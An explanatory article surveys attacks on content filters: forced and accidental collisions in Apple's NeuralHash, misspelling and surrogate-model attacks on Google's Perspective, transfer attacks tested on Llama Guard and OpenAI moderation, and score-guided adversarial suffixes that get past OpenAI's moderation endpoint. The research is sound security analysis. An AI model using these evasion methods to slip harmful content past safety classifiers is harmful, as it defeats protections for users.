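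An ordinary cryptographic hash is no good for this, since saving a photo at a different size changes the file and therefore the entire hash. A perceptual hash gives the same or nearly the same value to images that look alike. Apple's version, NeuralHash, first shrinks the photo to a standard size, and a neural network then turns it into an embedding of 128 numbers. The last step reduces the embedding $z$ to 96 bits. It uses 96 fixed vectors $b_1,\dots,b_{96}$, each of which defines a plane that cuts the space of embeddings in two. Each bit records on which side of one plane the photo lies:

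$$h_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b_i\cdot z\geq 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Two photos with similar embeddings lie on the same side of most or all of the planes. Two photos that look different but have the same 96 bits are a collision, which in this system could mean a false match.

In a review of possible attacks, Apple (2021) wrote that the phone would compare the photo's fingerprint with an encrypted database of known CSAM hashes, but the encryption would prevent the phone from learning the result. The phone would then attach an encrypted voucher to the photo. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only once an account had enough matches, initially 30. Opening them would give Apple a small version of each matching photo, which an employee would look at before Apple closed the account and reported the user.

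Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the hashes of known CSAM and found three false matches. To be careful, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million when it set the limit of 30 matches. At that rate, a user with a million harmless photos would have one false match on average.

### The extraction and the first collisions

A Reddit user called AsuharietYgvar found the code already on people's phones, in iOS 14.3. Apple had hidden it under obfuscated names, according to the post that iClarified reprinted. The user rebuilt the algorithm to run on any computer. AppleInsider reported that this version was out of date and that Apple would not use it. AsuharietYgvar thought it was genuine because the file names matched Apple's documentation and the testable parts behaved as Apple had described.

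In *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, Schneier (2021) reported both the extraction and the first collision on 18 August, about two weeks after Apple announced the plan. Apple had little reason to object to the inspection, since it repeatedly said in its review that security researchers could check its claims by examining the code. The blog Educated Guesswork had already remarked that these claims depended on people reverse-engineering the software.

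A few months later, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* how easily someone could produce collisions on purpose. They extracted the network from a Mac and, without access to the real database, made a substitute from the hashes of 20,580 dog photos. They then used the network's gradients to try to alter 10,000 unrelated pictures so that each had the same hash as one of the dog photos, and succeeded with 90.81% of them. The altered pictures had an average similarity to the originals of 0.96 on a common measure where 1 means identical, although some had visible patches of colour.

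For each picture, the team targeted the dog picture whose hash was already closest. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker with a large list can nearly always match some entry on it, but doesn't show how often the attacker could match a particular entry. It tests only the part of the system that runs on the device.

Struppek and colleagues were concerned that someone would send harmless-looking pictures to an innocent person to get that person reported. A government could do something similar with political images, by adding their hashes to the database or by circulating altered pictures that match existing entries. To try to prevent governments from adding such hashes, Apple would accept a hash only if child-safety organisations under at least two different governments had supplied it. Apple also planned to publish a single fingerprint of the entire database, so that users could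 confirm they all had the same database and auditors could check how Apple had assembled it. GitHub and Stable Diffusion's developers offered nothing comparable for their lists.

The 96 bits also reveal a little about the photo. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the hash alone, which of 1,000 kinds of object a picture showed. It was right 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. One hash therefore reveals very little, but a large collection from the same person could indicate what sort of pictures that person keeps. Apple's encryption would have prevented people from doing this with the database on their phones.

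### Faces that match by accident

Collisions also happen by accident. With a perfect 96-bit hash, you would expect the first match after about $2^{48}$ images, or 281 trillion. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that the first collision came after about 70,000 photos of celebrities' faces. Among 202,599 photos, they found 12 pairs of clearly different pictures that shared a hash. An equally large set of pictures without people produced none. They informed Apple, which reproduced all their results.

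Faces resemble one another too much for NeuralHash's network to make full use of its 96-bit hash. In a good hash, each bit is 1 for about half of all images and is independent of the other bits. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 either less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many bits tended to change together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that NeuralHash distinguishes faces only about as well as a perfect hash of 30.7 bits would.

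They estimate a false positive rate of 5.46% for 100 million such photos, which sounds disastrous for Apple. But this figure counts every face that shares a hash with any other face in the collection, whereas Apple would have compared photos only with its database. Suppose the database held a million similar portraits. A new portrait would then match one of them by accident with a probability of

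$$\frac{10^6}{2^{30.7}}\approx 0.0006,$$

or about one in 1,700. That is still nearly 600 times the rate Apple had assumed. Someone with 10,000 portraits could expect about six false matches, well short of 30. But this reassurance holds only if the matches occur independently, and people take many photos of the same few faces. If one picture of a child matches by accident, the next one from the same afternoon is more likely to match as well.

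These calculations use a narrow set of pictures. The celebrities mostly face the camera, and more than 70% of them are white. Nobody has repeated the test on CSAM, which few researchers can legally handle. Apple's three false matches in 100 million came from a test on ordinary photos, presumably of varied subjects, so both results can be correct.

### What the check on the server would have added

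Apple responded to the collisions by saying that its servers would run a second, secret perceptual hash. According to a report by Russell Brandom, quoted in mjtsai (2021), Apple told journalists that this hash would identify a forged match as an error before any employee saw it. Brandom added that an attacker would also need the hashes of known CSAM and more than 30 colliding pictures, and would have to get those pictures onto the victim's phone. Obtaining the hashes is perhaps the smallest of these obstacles, since an abuser who possesses such material can compute them.

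Apple did not add the second hash in reaction to the collisions, although the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that it had been part of the original design. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) dates Apple's review to 13 August, five days before Schneier reported the first collision. The review already explains that the second hash is there to reject pictures altered to cause a false match.

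If the two hashes are independent, the second is a strong protection against framing. An attacker who has extracted NeuralHash can adjust a picture until it matches, but cannot do the same for a hash that only Apple can run, so the picture would match the second hash only by luck. Using a different network does not guarantee independence, because adversarial examples often transfer between models, and a second network with similar training might make the same mistakes. Accidental matches between faces are a harder case, because two photos that match under one hash may also match under another. Apple published nothing that would allow anyone to judge how independent the second hash is.

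The employee who reviews the pictures would catch most of the false matches that got past both hashes. The second hash would still be useful because it would keep attackers from overwhelming reviewers with forged matches and spare innocent users from having a stranger look at their photos.

The second check could not catch anything the first one missed, because Apple's servers would run it only on photos that had already matched on the phone. A report required a match on both hashes, so the secret hash protected innocent people from the consequences of the extraction but did not make the filter harder to evade. To catch what the phone missed, the servers would have to examine every photo, as WeChat's servers do with images in chats, but Apple had designed the system so that its servers would learn nothing about photos that did not match.

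Apple's design also hid match results from users, which matters more for evasion. Someone with a copy of NeuralHash could compute the fingerprint of any photo but could not find out whether it was in the database, because the phone did not have that information. The only visible sign of a match was a closed account and a report to the authorities. By contrast, someone testing Copilot's word list could see at once whether a word had made Copilot stop.

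| | On the user's device | What reading it reveals | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's word list | Hashes of 1,170 words and the way to compute them | Most likely every ordinary word on the list | Long, unusual entries |
| Apple's filter for image requests | Instructions in English | The twelve categories | How the model applies them, unless the reader can run it |
| NeuralHash | The hash function and an encrypted database | The fingerprint of any photo | Which images are in the database, and the second hash |

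A hash algorithm kept on a server can still leak. Educated Guesswork notes that email and search companies can hide their algorithm, usually Microsoft's PhotoDNA, because they run it on their own machines, whereas Apple had to put NeuralHash on the phone. But PhotoDNA leaked too. Microsoft has never published it, yet Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran it on their own computers using code that others had made public. Among the same 202,599 faces, they found one pair of different people whose hashes were close enough to match under the stricter of two settings that earlier researchers had recommended, and 32 pairs under the looser one. Microsoft has not said which setting it uses. A company that relies on a secret second hash should therefore expect to have to replace it and make sure it can.

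### What became of the plan

Apple postponed the system in September 2021. CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022) reported that the company dropped it in December 2022. In a statement that Gizmodo reprinted, Apple said that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data".

Apple gave a fuller explanation in 2023, when Erik Neuenschwander, who was responsible for privacy and child safety at the company, wrote to a child-safety group. According to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), he wrote that scanning could give attackers new openings and draw innocent people into "dystopian dragnets". He also feared that a tool built to look for one kind of content would create demands to look for others. These are mostly objections to scanning itself, which a better hash would not have resolved.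 The collisions probably strengthened the critics' case, but it would be wrong to say that reverse-engineering made Apple drop the system.

Apple turned instead to Communication Safety, a feature it had been developing at the same time that warns children about nude pictures in their messages. This filter also runs on the device, so people can extract and study it as they did NeuralHash, but a forged match does much less harm. In the version Apple described in 2021, a child who opened a wrongly flagged picture would see something harmless, and at worst the parents would get a notification and could look at the picture themselves.

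Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that a new version seems to have arrived on Macs in early 2024, with about the same rate of accidental matches. Apple has not said what it is for.

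## Google's Perspective API and substitute toxicity classifiers

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the moderation classifier Perspective in 2017. Unlike Copilot's word list or NeuralHash, it runs only on Google's servers. Websites send a comment to its API and get back a score between 0 and 1 for how toxic the comment is.

### What Perspective scores and who has used it

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that the people who labelled the training comments could call a comment toxic for either reason alone. Someone who relied on the published definition would therefore expect Perspective to flag fewer comments than it does.

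Perspective also returns separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, threats, identity attacks and profanity, and it covers 18 languages. It has no information about who is writing to whom, so an insult and a joke between friends with the same wording get the same score. It ignores everything after the first 501 characters, a limit the documentation does not mention.

Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments are toxic, far more than on most websites. Suppose that a score $p$ is exactly the probability that a comment from such a collection is toxic. On a site where a share $\pi$ of comments is toxic, the probability becomes

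$$p'=\frac{p\,\pi}{p\,\pi+(1-p)(1-\pi)}.$$

In a large set of Wikipedia comments that Google's parent company released, 9.5% are toxic. At that rate, a comment that scores 0.9 has a 49% probability of being toxic, and one that scores 0.7, a threshold researchers often use, has a probability of only 20%. Operators have to choose thresholds that suit their own sites, so a comment whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 may pass on one site but not another.

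Jigsaw (2021) said in a press release that Perspective received 500 million requests a day. The New York Times used its scores to decide which comments moderators should see first. The gaming platform FACEIT used them to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a person. Coral, a comment system owned by Vox Media, warned people before they posted, and in one study 40% of users then changed their comment. Such warnings encourage politeness, but a determined commenter can also use them to test whether a misspelled insult will pass.

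Companies that build language models became heavy users of Perspective too. OODA Loop's *Google's Jigsaw was trying to fight toxic speech with AI* (2023), a summary of an interview with Perspective's lead engineer, names Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that wanted to know how toxic their models' output was. Some developers also used the scores to remove text from their training data.

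Google is retiring Perspective, which will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company attributes the decision to advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped accepting new access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

### Changing a few letters by hand

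In February 2017, soon after Perspective's launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*) tested nine of the example comments on its demonstration page. They misspelled the offensive words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces, then checked the new scores. They also negated the original comments, for example by changing one that called people stupid to say that they were not.

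| Version of the nine comments | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 85% | 91% |
| Offensive words misspelled or broken up | 2% | 14% | 20% |
| Negated | 65% | 76% | 84% |

Perspective scored comments with misspelled insults about as low as harmless ones, although a reader would still recognise the insults. Adding a negation hardly lowered the score, so Perspective still flagged sentences that denied an insult. It apparently reacted more to particular words than to the meaning of the sentence.

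Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings, so an attacker needed the live score to find out which edits worked. An edit that worked in one comment was likely to work on the same word in another. The attacker could therefore keep a list of altered words and make few further queries. However, the attack's success rate cannot be estimated from nine comments with hand-picked edits.

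"Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments" suggests training the classifier on misspelled insults, running a spell checker first, or temporarily blocking users whose comments the classifier repeatedly flags. Training data can't include every possible misspelling, and a spell checker may cause more false positives. Blocking works only against users who experiment on the site itself, because someone who tests spellings on a public demonstration page can then post a comment that passes on the first attempt.

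Perspective's developers had already described it as early-stage research, and had published models and data so outsiders could look for weaknesses. Jigsaw later ran public competitions and kept retraining the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues credit Jigsaw with publishing its own failures, which is rare among commercial providers. But it did not number the versions or list what had changed, so outsiders cannot tell which update, if any, dealt with the misspellings.

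Updates to Perspective could be large. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Google may therefore have substantially changed the classifier since a 2017 result was obtained.

### A network that imitates an attack

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) avoided this kind of trial and error by making their adversarial examples on a surrogate and sending Perspective only the finished comments.

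The surrogate was trained on 160,000 human-labeled Wikipedia comments, 9.5% of which are toxic. It reads a comment character by character and returns the probability that it is toxic. Given a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, it scored the toxic one higher 96.5% of the time, about as well as the leading entries in the public competition for which the data was released.

With white-box access to the surrogate, the team could use HotFlip, an existing attack that replaces one character at a time. HotFlip looks for the replacement that most increases the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is. It represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the row says which character it is. Replacing character $a$ at position $i$ with character $b$ moves that 1, and the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

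$$\Delta L\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}.$$

With the team's set of 96 characters, a 100-character comment has 9,500 possible single-character replacements. Testing them all would take 9,500 runs of the surrogate, but a single gradient computation estimates the effect of every one. HotFlip then makes a promising replacement and repeats the process on the new text. It keeps several candidates because the best first replacement does not always lead to the best result.

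The team ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded every step of the successful attacks. They used these records to train a second network, DistFlip, to predict which character in a text HotFlip would replace and with what. DistFlip needs neither gradients nor a search, and uses the surrogate only to check when to stop.

DistFlip's best version needed 5.05 replacements on average to fool the surrogate, compared with about 4.5 for the two standard versions of HotFlip, the attack it imitated, and 56 for random replacements. It was also 19 to 39 times as fast as HotFlip. The averages are high because about 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities. For the others, DistFlip needed fewer than two replacements.

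DistFlip's greater speed saves computing time on the attacker's own machine but doesn't save queries to Perspective, since HotFlip also runs entirely on the surrogate. At roughly 60 milliseconds per comment, DistFlip would mainly help someone who wanted to alter many comments.

In the test on Perspective, DistFlip altered 136 randomly chosen toxic comments until the surrogate no longer classified them as toxic. Perspective's average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and its label changed for 42% of the comments. With so few comments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 50%.

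Gil and colleagues counted a comment in the 42% if its label changed from toxic (above 0.7) to either uncertain (between 0.3 and 0.7) or non-toxic (below 0.3). A site that publishes everything below 0.7 would have let all of these comments through, while one that sends uncertain comments to a moderator would have stopped some of them. The team does not say how many fell below 0.3.

The scores also fell much less than in the 2017 experiment, where the attackers could see Perspective's score after every edit. The comments and probably the classifier were different, so the two results do not show how much seeing the score helped, but they are consistent with it helping a great deal.

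### Whether this was model extraction

This was a transfer attack from a model trained on public data. It was not model extraction, because the team trained both networks without Perspective's outputs and queried the service only to measure the result. They did not measure how closely the surrogate matched Perspective.

The public data was unusually suitable, though, because it came from the company behind Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues also note that the labels in public toxicity datasets usually follow the annotation scheme that Jigsaw used for Perspective's own training data. The surrogate and Perspective had therefore probably learned from similar judgments, so they were more likely to make the same mistakes. An attacker might do worse against a filter whose owner has released no comparable data.

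Extraction would have been feasible. Perspective was free, offered larger quotas on request and responded in about 100 milliseconds. At that speed, labelling all 160,000 comments one after another would have taken about four and a half hours.

### Attackers with less information

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, assumed a weaker attacker. They argued that ordinary users don't see scores or gradients. But users notice roughly what gets flagged and can download public datasets.

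The team used 1.8 million public comments to identify words associated with toxicity. They then disguised those words in other comments with scrambled letters, similar-looking characters or common kinds of misspelling, and padded the comments by repeating harmless passages. They chose the edits at random, without querying the classifier they were attacking.

They tested the attack on four of their own classifiers, not on Perspective. The strongest, based on BERT, a language model that Google had released for anyone to adapt, caught 91% of toxic Wikipedia comments before the edits and 60% afterwards. The simplest classifier's detection rate fell from 82% to 34%. The attack therefore requires only a good idea of which words matter to the classifier, not a surrogate in the usual sense.

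The disguised words accounted for most of the drop in detection. Padding alone reduced the BERT classifier's detection rate only from 91% to 88%. This kind of dilution had worked much better against Stable Diffusion's filter, but a classifier trained on labelled comments can learn to flag a comment for a single insult.

Kurita and colleagues point out that people wrote the comments in these datasets when no toxicity filter was in place. They had no reason to disguise their insults, so a classifier trained on the comments learns from few disguised examples. Adding altered comments to the training data raised the BERT classifier's detection rate from 60% to 77%. Averaging its predictions with those of a second model, trained to reconstruct disguised words from their context, raised the rate to 80%. This was still well below 91%, even though the defenders knew how the attacker would alter the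 words.

### Copying first, then transferring

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) carried out extraction attacks on four BERT-based classifiers that they had built themselves to label the sentiment or topic of a text. They sent each classifier other texts of a similar kind, collected its scores, and trained a copy on the texts and scores. They then used the copy's gradients to choose which words to misspell and tested the misspelled texts on the original.

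The copies were nearly as accurate as the targets on three of the tasks, and 9 percentage points less accurate on the fourth. At the prices Google charged for similar services, the queries would have cost between $7.10 and $520. Between 36% and 65% of the adversarial examples fooled the target. The lowest rate, 36%, was for classifying reviews as positive or negative, the task most like a filter's choice between allowing and blocking. Using five times as many queries raised that rate to 43%.

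Returning only a label, without scores, reduced the success rate of the transferred examples by 8 to 15 percentage points, although the copies were nearly as accurate as those trained on scores. The detail in the scores apparently helped the copy reproduce the target's weaknesses, which accuracy does not measure. Examples also transferred less well when the copy and the target differed. On news topics, the success rate fell from 48% to 28% when the target was a larger model of a different type.

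He et al. show that attacks using the extracted copy's gradients transferred better than other attacks, but they did not compare the copy with a surrogate trained on public labels. So the results do not show whether someone attacking a toxicity filter would gain much by copying it first.

### The same examples against several filters

An attacker who develops examples on surrogate classifiers can try them on any number of other filters. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) trained three local classifiers on public comments and tweets, then ran 25 variants of known attacks on them. This produced about 937,000 altered texts that fooled a local classifier. After removing duplicates and poor examples, the team kept about 265,000 and tested some of them on four filters that had not been used to create them.

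They also altered harmless texts until a local classifier labeled them toxic. The table gives the share of altered toxic texts that each filter missed and the share of altered harmless comments that it wrongly flagged.

| Filter | Toxic comments missed | Toxic tweets missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| detoxify, an open classifier | 36% | 36% | 81% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 22% | 36% | 33% |
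| Llama Guard, a guardrail model from Meta | 77% | 67% | 3% |
| NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5 | 9% | 7% | 60% |

Llama Guard missed twice as many comments as detoxify. One would expect detoxify to miss more, because it was trained on Jigsaw's public data, like two of the team's local classifiers, and attacks should transfer to it more easily. The difference probably has more to do with Llama Guard's own policy on unsafe content, which a merely rude comment may not violate, than with transfer.

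The figures are plain miss rates, so they include texts that a filter would also have missed in the original wording. Zhu and colleagues report that the miss rates rose when they altered the texts, so the edits had an effect, but they don't account for all of the 77% of comments that got past Llama Guard. The team tested versions that are now old and did not test Perspective.

NeMo Guardrails did the opposite of Llama Guard, missing few toxic comments but flagging most harmless ones, so part of its apparent strength may come from classifying odd-looking text as toxic.

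The team found a similar problem when they retrained detoxify on altered toxic comments. Its miss rate fell from 54% to 23%, but the share of altered harmless comments it flagged rose from 2% to 23%. It had apparently learned to associate the alterations with toxicity. When the team added enough altered harmless comments to the training data, wrongful flags fell to 4% and the miss rate stayed at 23%.

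### Switching off part of a classifier

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of a classifier that an attack exploits. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on Wikipedia comments and on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. A white-box attack that replaces words changed the labels of 33% to 69% of the texts.

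They also report that the classifiers' accuracy fell from around 80% to almost zero. This drop greatly exaggerates the effect of altering the texts, because they apparently measured accuracy only on altered texts that had already fooled the classifier, which guarantees a score near zero.

The attack success rates also include harmless comments that the attack caused the classifier to label toxic. The test set of Wikipedia comments contained 7,400 texts, of which only 583 were toxic, and the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times. At least 4,443 of these successes, or 88%, must have been on harmless comments. These errors are a real weakness in the classifier, but they do not help anyone get an insult past a filter.

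The proposed repair requires no retraining. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, small components that determine which other words the model considers when it processes a word. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched them off one at a time. On Wikipedia comments, switching off a single head in RoBERTa restored the right answer for 70% of the altered texts. They reported that performance on unaltered text fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

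Their other results suggest a less favourable explanation. Switching off the same head reduced accuracy from 80% to 68% on a test set in which half the comments were toxic, so the head seems to be important for recognising toxicity. Without it, the classifier calls more comments harmless, which is the right answer for most of the altered Wikipedia comments because most were harmless before they were altered. An operator who wants to stop evasion would need to know how many altered toxic comments the repaired classifier catches.

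ToxiGen is a better test because about half of its statements are toxic. On this dataset, switching off one head restored about 24% of the correct answers, and retraining on altered examples worked better. For Llama Guard 2, a larger guardrail model, the figure was 37%.

The repair helped some groups more than others. With BERT on Wikipedia comments, switching off two heads restored the right answer for 90% of altered comments mentioning Hindus, but for about 50% of those mentioning Black people. On ToxiGen, statements about Native Americans benefited most, while those about Chinese or disabled people benefited least. These figures measure the effect of the repair, not how often the attack succeeded against each group. The ToxiGen figures are rough because they come from about 700 altered statements across 13 groups.

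Perspective treats groups unequally even when no one is trying to evade it. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it disproportionately flagged African-American English and slurs that the targeted groups use for themselves. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Insults in Hindi may therefore not need any disguise, and people whose ordinary speech gets flagged have a reason to disguise harmless comments.

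### Whether altered text is still toxic

A program that counts only changed labels also records a success when an edit removes the insult. This happens most easily when software replaces whole words. Zhu and colleagues describe an attack that replaced "incompetent" with "capable", turning an insult into something close to praise.

Human raters judged random samples of 200 texts. Before filtering, they considered 88.5% of the altered texts toxic and 79.6% natural. After filtering, the figures were 94.2% and 86.0%.

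The remaining 6% can greatly affect a good filter's measured miss rate. NeMo Guardrails missed 8.9% of the altered comments. If these included all the texts that were no longer toxic, two thirds of its apparent errors would be correct decisions, and its real misses would be only about 3% of the comments. The same correction would make little difference to Llama Guard's 77% miss rate.

Misspellings are safer in this respect, because the reader can usually still recognise the word. Gil and colleagues had five people rate 150 sentences. The raters called 89.8% of the unaltered toxic sentences toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. The altered sentences came from a version of DistFlip that makes more replacements than the one used on Perspective, so the comments sent to Perspective were probably at least as readable.

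Even the unaltered sentences did not reach 100%, because people disagree about what is toxic. Some of the texts that failed in Zhu and colleagues' samples may therefore have been doubtful before anyone altered them.

The evidence from Kurita and colleagues is weaker. Ten people rated 200 comments and judged the original more toxic than the altered version in 14% of cases, which was not statistically significant. But only half of the original comments were toxic. If most of the 14% came from that half, the edits may have made about a quarter of the toxic comments less toxic.

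None of these checks separately covered the comments that got past the target classifier. Those comments matter most, and a larger share of them may well have lost their toxicity than in a random sample. Naturalness matters less to an abuser, because a clumsily misspelled insult still reaches its victim, although it is easier for a moderator or another classifier to detect.

### After the shutdown

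Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat the attacks on it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but not the texts, as a fixed reference for later research. Anyone who obtains the original datasets could use the scores to train a surrogate of Perspective without querying it.

Such a surrogate might still help an evader. Researchers have trained other classifiers using Perspective's scores as labels, which made those classifiers partial copies of Perspective, including its mistakes. Adversarial examples made on the surrogate could transfer to them.

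Websites have to replace Perspective by the end of the year. On the forum of Discourse, whose discussion software has a Perspective plug-in, users were told to switch to general-purpose language models. Hartmann and colleagues would prefer a successor with numbered versions and public weights, training data and labelling instructions, so that researchers can explain its biases, whereas they could only measure Perspective's. Publishing the weights would also let evaders compute gradients directly, which Gil and colleagues had to build a surrogate model to obtain.

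## OpenAI's moderation endpoint and search guided by its scores

OpenAI has run a free moderation service since 2022, and websites that lose Perspective at the end of this year could switch to it. Developers call it the moderation endpoint, after the web address where their software sends texts and images. Like Perspective, it returns scores, so anyone can alter a text and check whether the score falls. Hosseini and colleagues did this by hand with nine comments on Perspective. In 2024, another team used a program to do it with hundreds of texts on OpenAI's classifier and succeeded with almost all of them.

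### What the endpoint returns

OpenAI's guide lists 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on breaking the law, with narrower categories for cases such as threats. For each category, the endpoint returns a score and a flag that is true if the classifier detects a violation. Only six categories work for images. In the others, a picture sent without text always scores 0, so a developer who has not read the guide could mistake a hateful picture for a harmless one.

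*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not publish the thresholds that turn scores into flags. But the endpoint returns both the score and the flag, so an outsider can narrow a threshold down to the range between the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged one.

The endpoint now runs omni-moderation-2024-09-26, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). This model is a version of GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that also accepts images. Its predecessor, text-moderation-007, accepted only text. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, dates its shutdown to 27 October 2025.

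The rate limits depend on the type of account. According to *omni-moderation*, the model's page in OpenAI's documentation, users without a paid account were limited to 250 requests a minute, 5,000 a day and 10,000 tokens a minute. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model divides text into. Customers in the highest paid tier got 5,000 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute, with no daily limit. OpenAI has since renamed its paid tiers, so the figures may have changed.

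### How OpenAI trained the classifier

Violations are rare in OpenAI's traffic. Only 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled concerned self-harm, so people labelling random texts would have spent nearly all their time on harmless ones. The team instead scored a large batch of traffic with the latest version of the classifier, then labelled a mix of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way violated the policy, compared with 3.4% of random ones. The team then retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

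This finds borderline cases efficiently but is a poor way to find successful evasions. A text that completely evades the classifier has a score near 0, so it can enter the training data only through the random group. Before each release, testers also looked for weaknesses by hand. They found, for example, that a "#" raised the score for hate, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Manual testing can find a flaw like this but is unlikely to find one that depends on an odd combination of tokens.

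OpenAI describes a similar cycle for the current model and reports its accuracy on a public test set that Markov and colleagues also used. On a measure where 1 is perfect, scores rose from 0.62 to 0.83 for harassment and from 0.74 to 0.88 for violence, but stayed at about 0.8 for hate. OpenAI reports no test against people trying to evade the model.

### How a score guides the search

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, attacked text-moderation-007, which OpenAI called its most robust moderation model at the time. Unlike Gil and colleagues, they used no surrogate. They left each harmful text as it was and added a suffix, a short string of tokens at the end. Their program repeatedly changed the suffix, submitted the result and kept the changes that lowered the scores. If $x$ is the text, $z$ the suffix and $s_k$ the score for category $k$,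 the program tried to make

$$L(z)=\sum_k s_k(x+z)$$

as small as possible, where $x+z$ is the text followed by the suffix. This works without knowing the thresholds. Scores are never negative, so once their sum falls below the lowest threshold, every single score is below its own threshold too.

To see how much the scores help, suppose that one change in 100 lowers the score and that a text needs four such changes to pass. A searcher who sees the score can recognise and keep each useful change, so finding four takes about 400 tries. With only the label, the searcher sees "block" until all four changes are in place. If they can do no better than guess all four at once, each try has a one in 100 million chance of passing.

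Real filters are less regular than this. A single lucky change may be enough to evade one, and a searcher who sees only labels can use better methods than guessing.

The scores have to be steady for the search to work, since random variation could hide a small improvement. When Hayase and colleagues submitted the same input 1,000 times, the scores varied by only about 0.0004 around an average of 0.02, so the team ignored the variation.

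### One suffix for many texts

The team tested the attack on 574 harmful strings from an earlier study of attacks on language models. In the harder version, the program had to find a single suffix that would work on any text. It searched for a suffix that minimised the average total score of 20 randomly chosen strings, and the team then tried the result on the other 554. An attempt counted as a success if the endpoint did not flag the text in any category.

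In the easier version, the program looked for a separate suffix for each string. Each request to the endpoint could contain 32 inputs, so there were 32 times as many classifications as requests.

| Attack | Length of suffix | Requests | Classifications | Strings without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix for all | 20 tokens | 2,000 | 64,000 | 99.2% |
| One suffix for all | 5 tokens | 40,000 | 1,280,000 | 94.8% |
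| Separate suffixes | 20 tokens | 10 per string | 320 per string | 91.4% |
| Separate suffixes | 5 tokens | 10 per string | 320 per string | 83.8% |

The short suffix needed 20 times as many requests as the long one and still did worse, presumably because five tokens leave less room for changes. The long suffix took 64,000 classifications, which is fewer than an attacker would need at 320 per text to send more than 200 texts. Anyone who gets the suffix from someone else needs no search at all, but an operator who discovers a widely shared suffix can block it.

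Today's limits would not prevent a search of this size. At 50 tokens each, 64,000 inputs contain 3.2 million tokens, which a free account could submit in less than five and a half hours. The search for the five-token suffix would take at least eight days because of the daily limit on requests.

The program had to test each candidate suffix on all 20 training strings, so the 64,000 classifications cover only 3,200 candidates. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ possible 20-token suffixes. Trying 3,200 of them can succeed only if the scores guide the search well or if a great many suffixes work. The experiment does not show which is true, because the team did not repeat it using only the labels.

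Hayase and colleagues also attacked the first version of Meta's Llama Guard, using a separate suffix for each string. After 320 classifications per string, 87% of the strings passed with 20-token suffixes and 59% with five-token suffixes, compared with 91% and 84% for OpenAI's model. The gap shrank as the search went on. Some of the gap may come from strings that each filter would have missed without a suffix, so the figures are weak evidence that Llama Guard was harder to fool.

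### What weakens the result

OpenAI's text-moderation-007 did not flag 197 of the 574 strings (34%) even before they were altered. Some of these may not have been errors, because the model had no category for advice on breaking the law. OpenAI added that category in its next moderation model.

If 34% of the 554 validation strings would also have passed unaltered, about 364 needed the attack. The 20-token suffix failed on only four or five strings, so it worked on nearly 99% of those 364, and the five-token suffix worked on about 92%. Excluding the strings that would have passed anyway therefore hardly changes the main result. It matters more for the quick attack with separate suffixes, where the five-token success rate drops from 84% to about 75% if the published figure covers all 574 strings.

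A more serious objection is that the suffixes look like noise. Hayase and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, which is high for random tokens. Such a filter would probably also block some unusual but harmless messages, such as computer code or lists of part numbers. The team thought an attacker might evade the filter by restricting the search to fluent suffixes, but did not test this.

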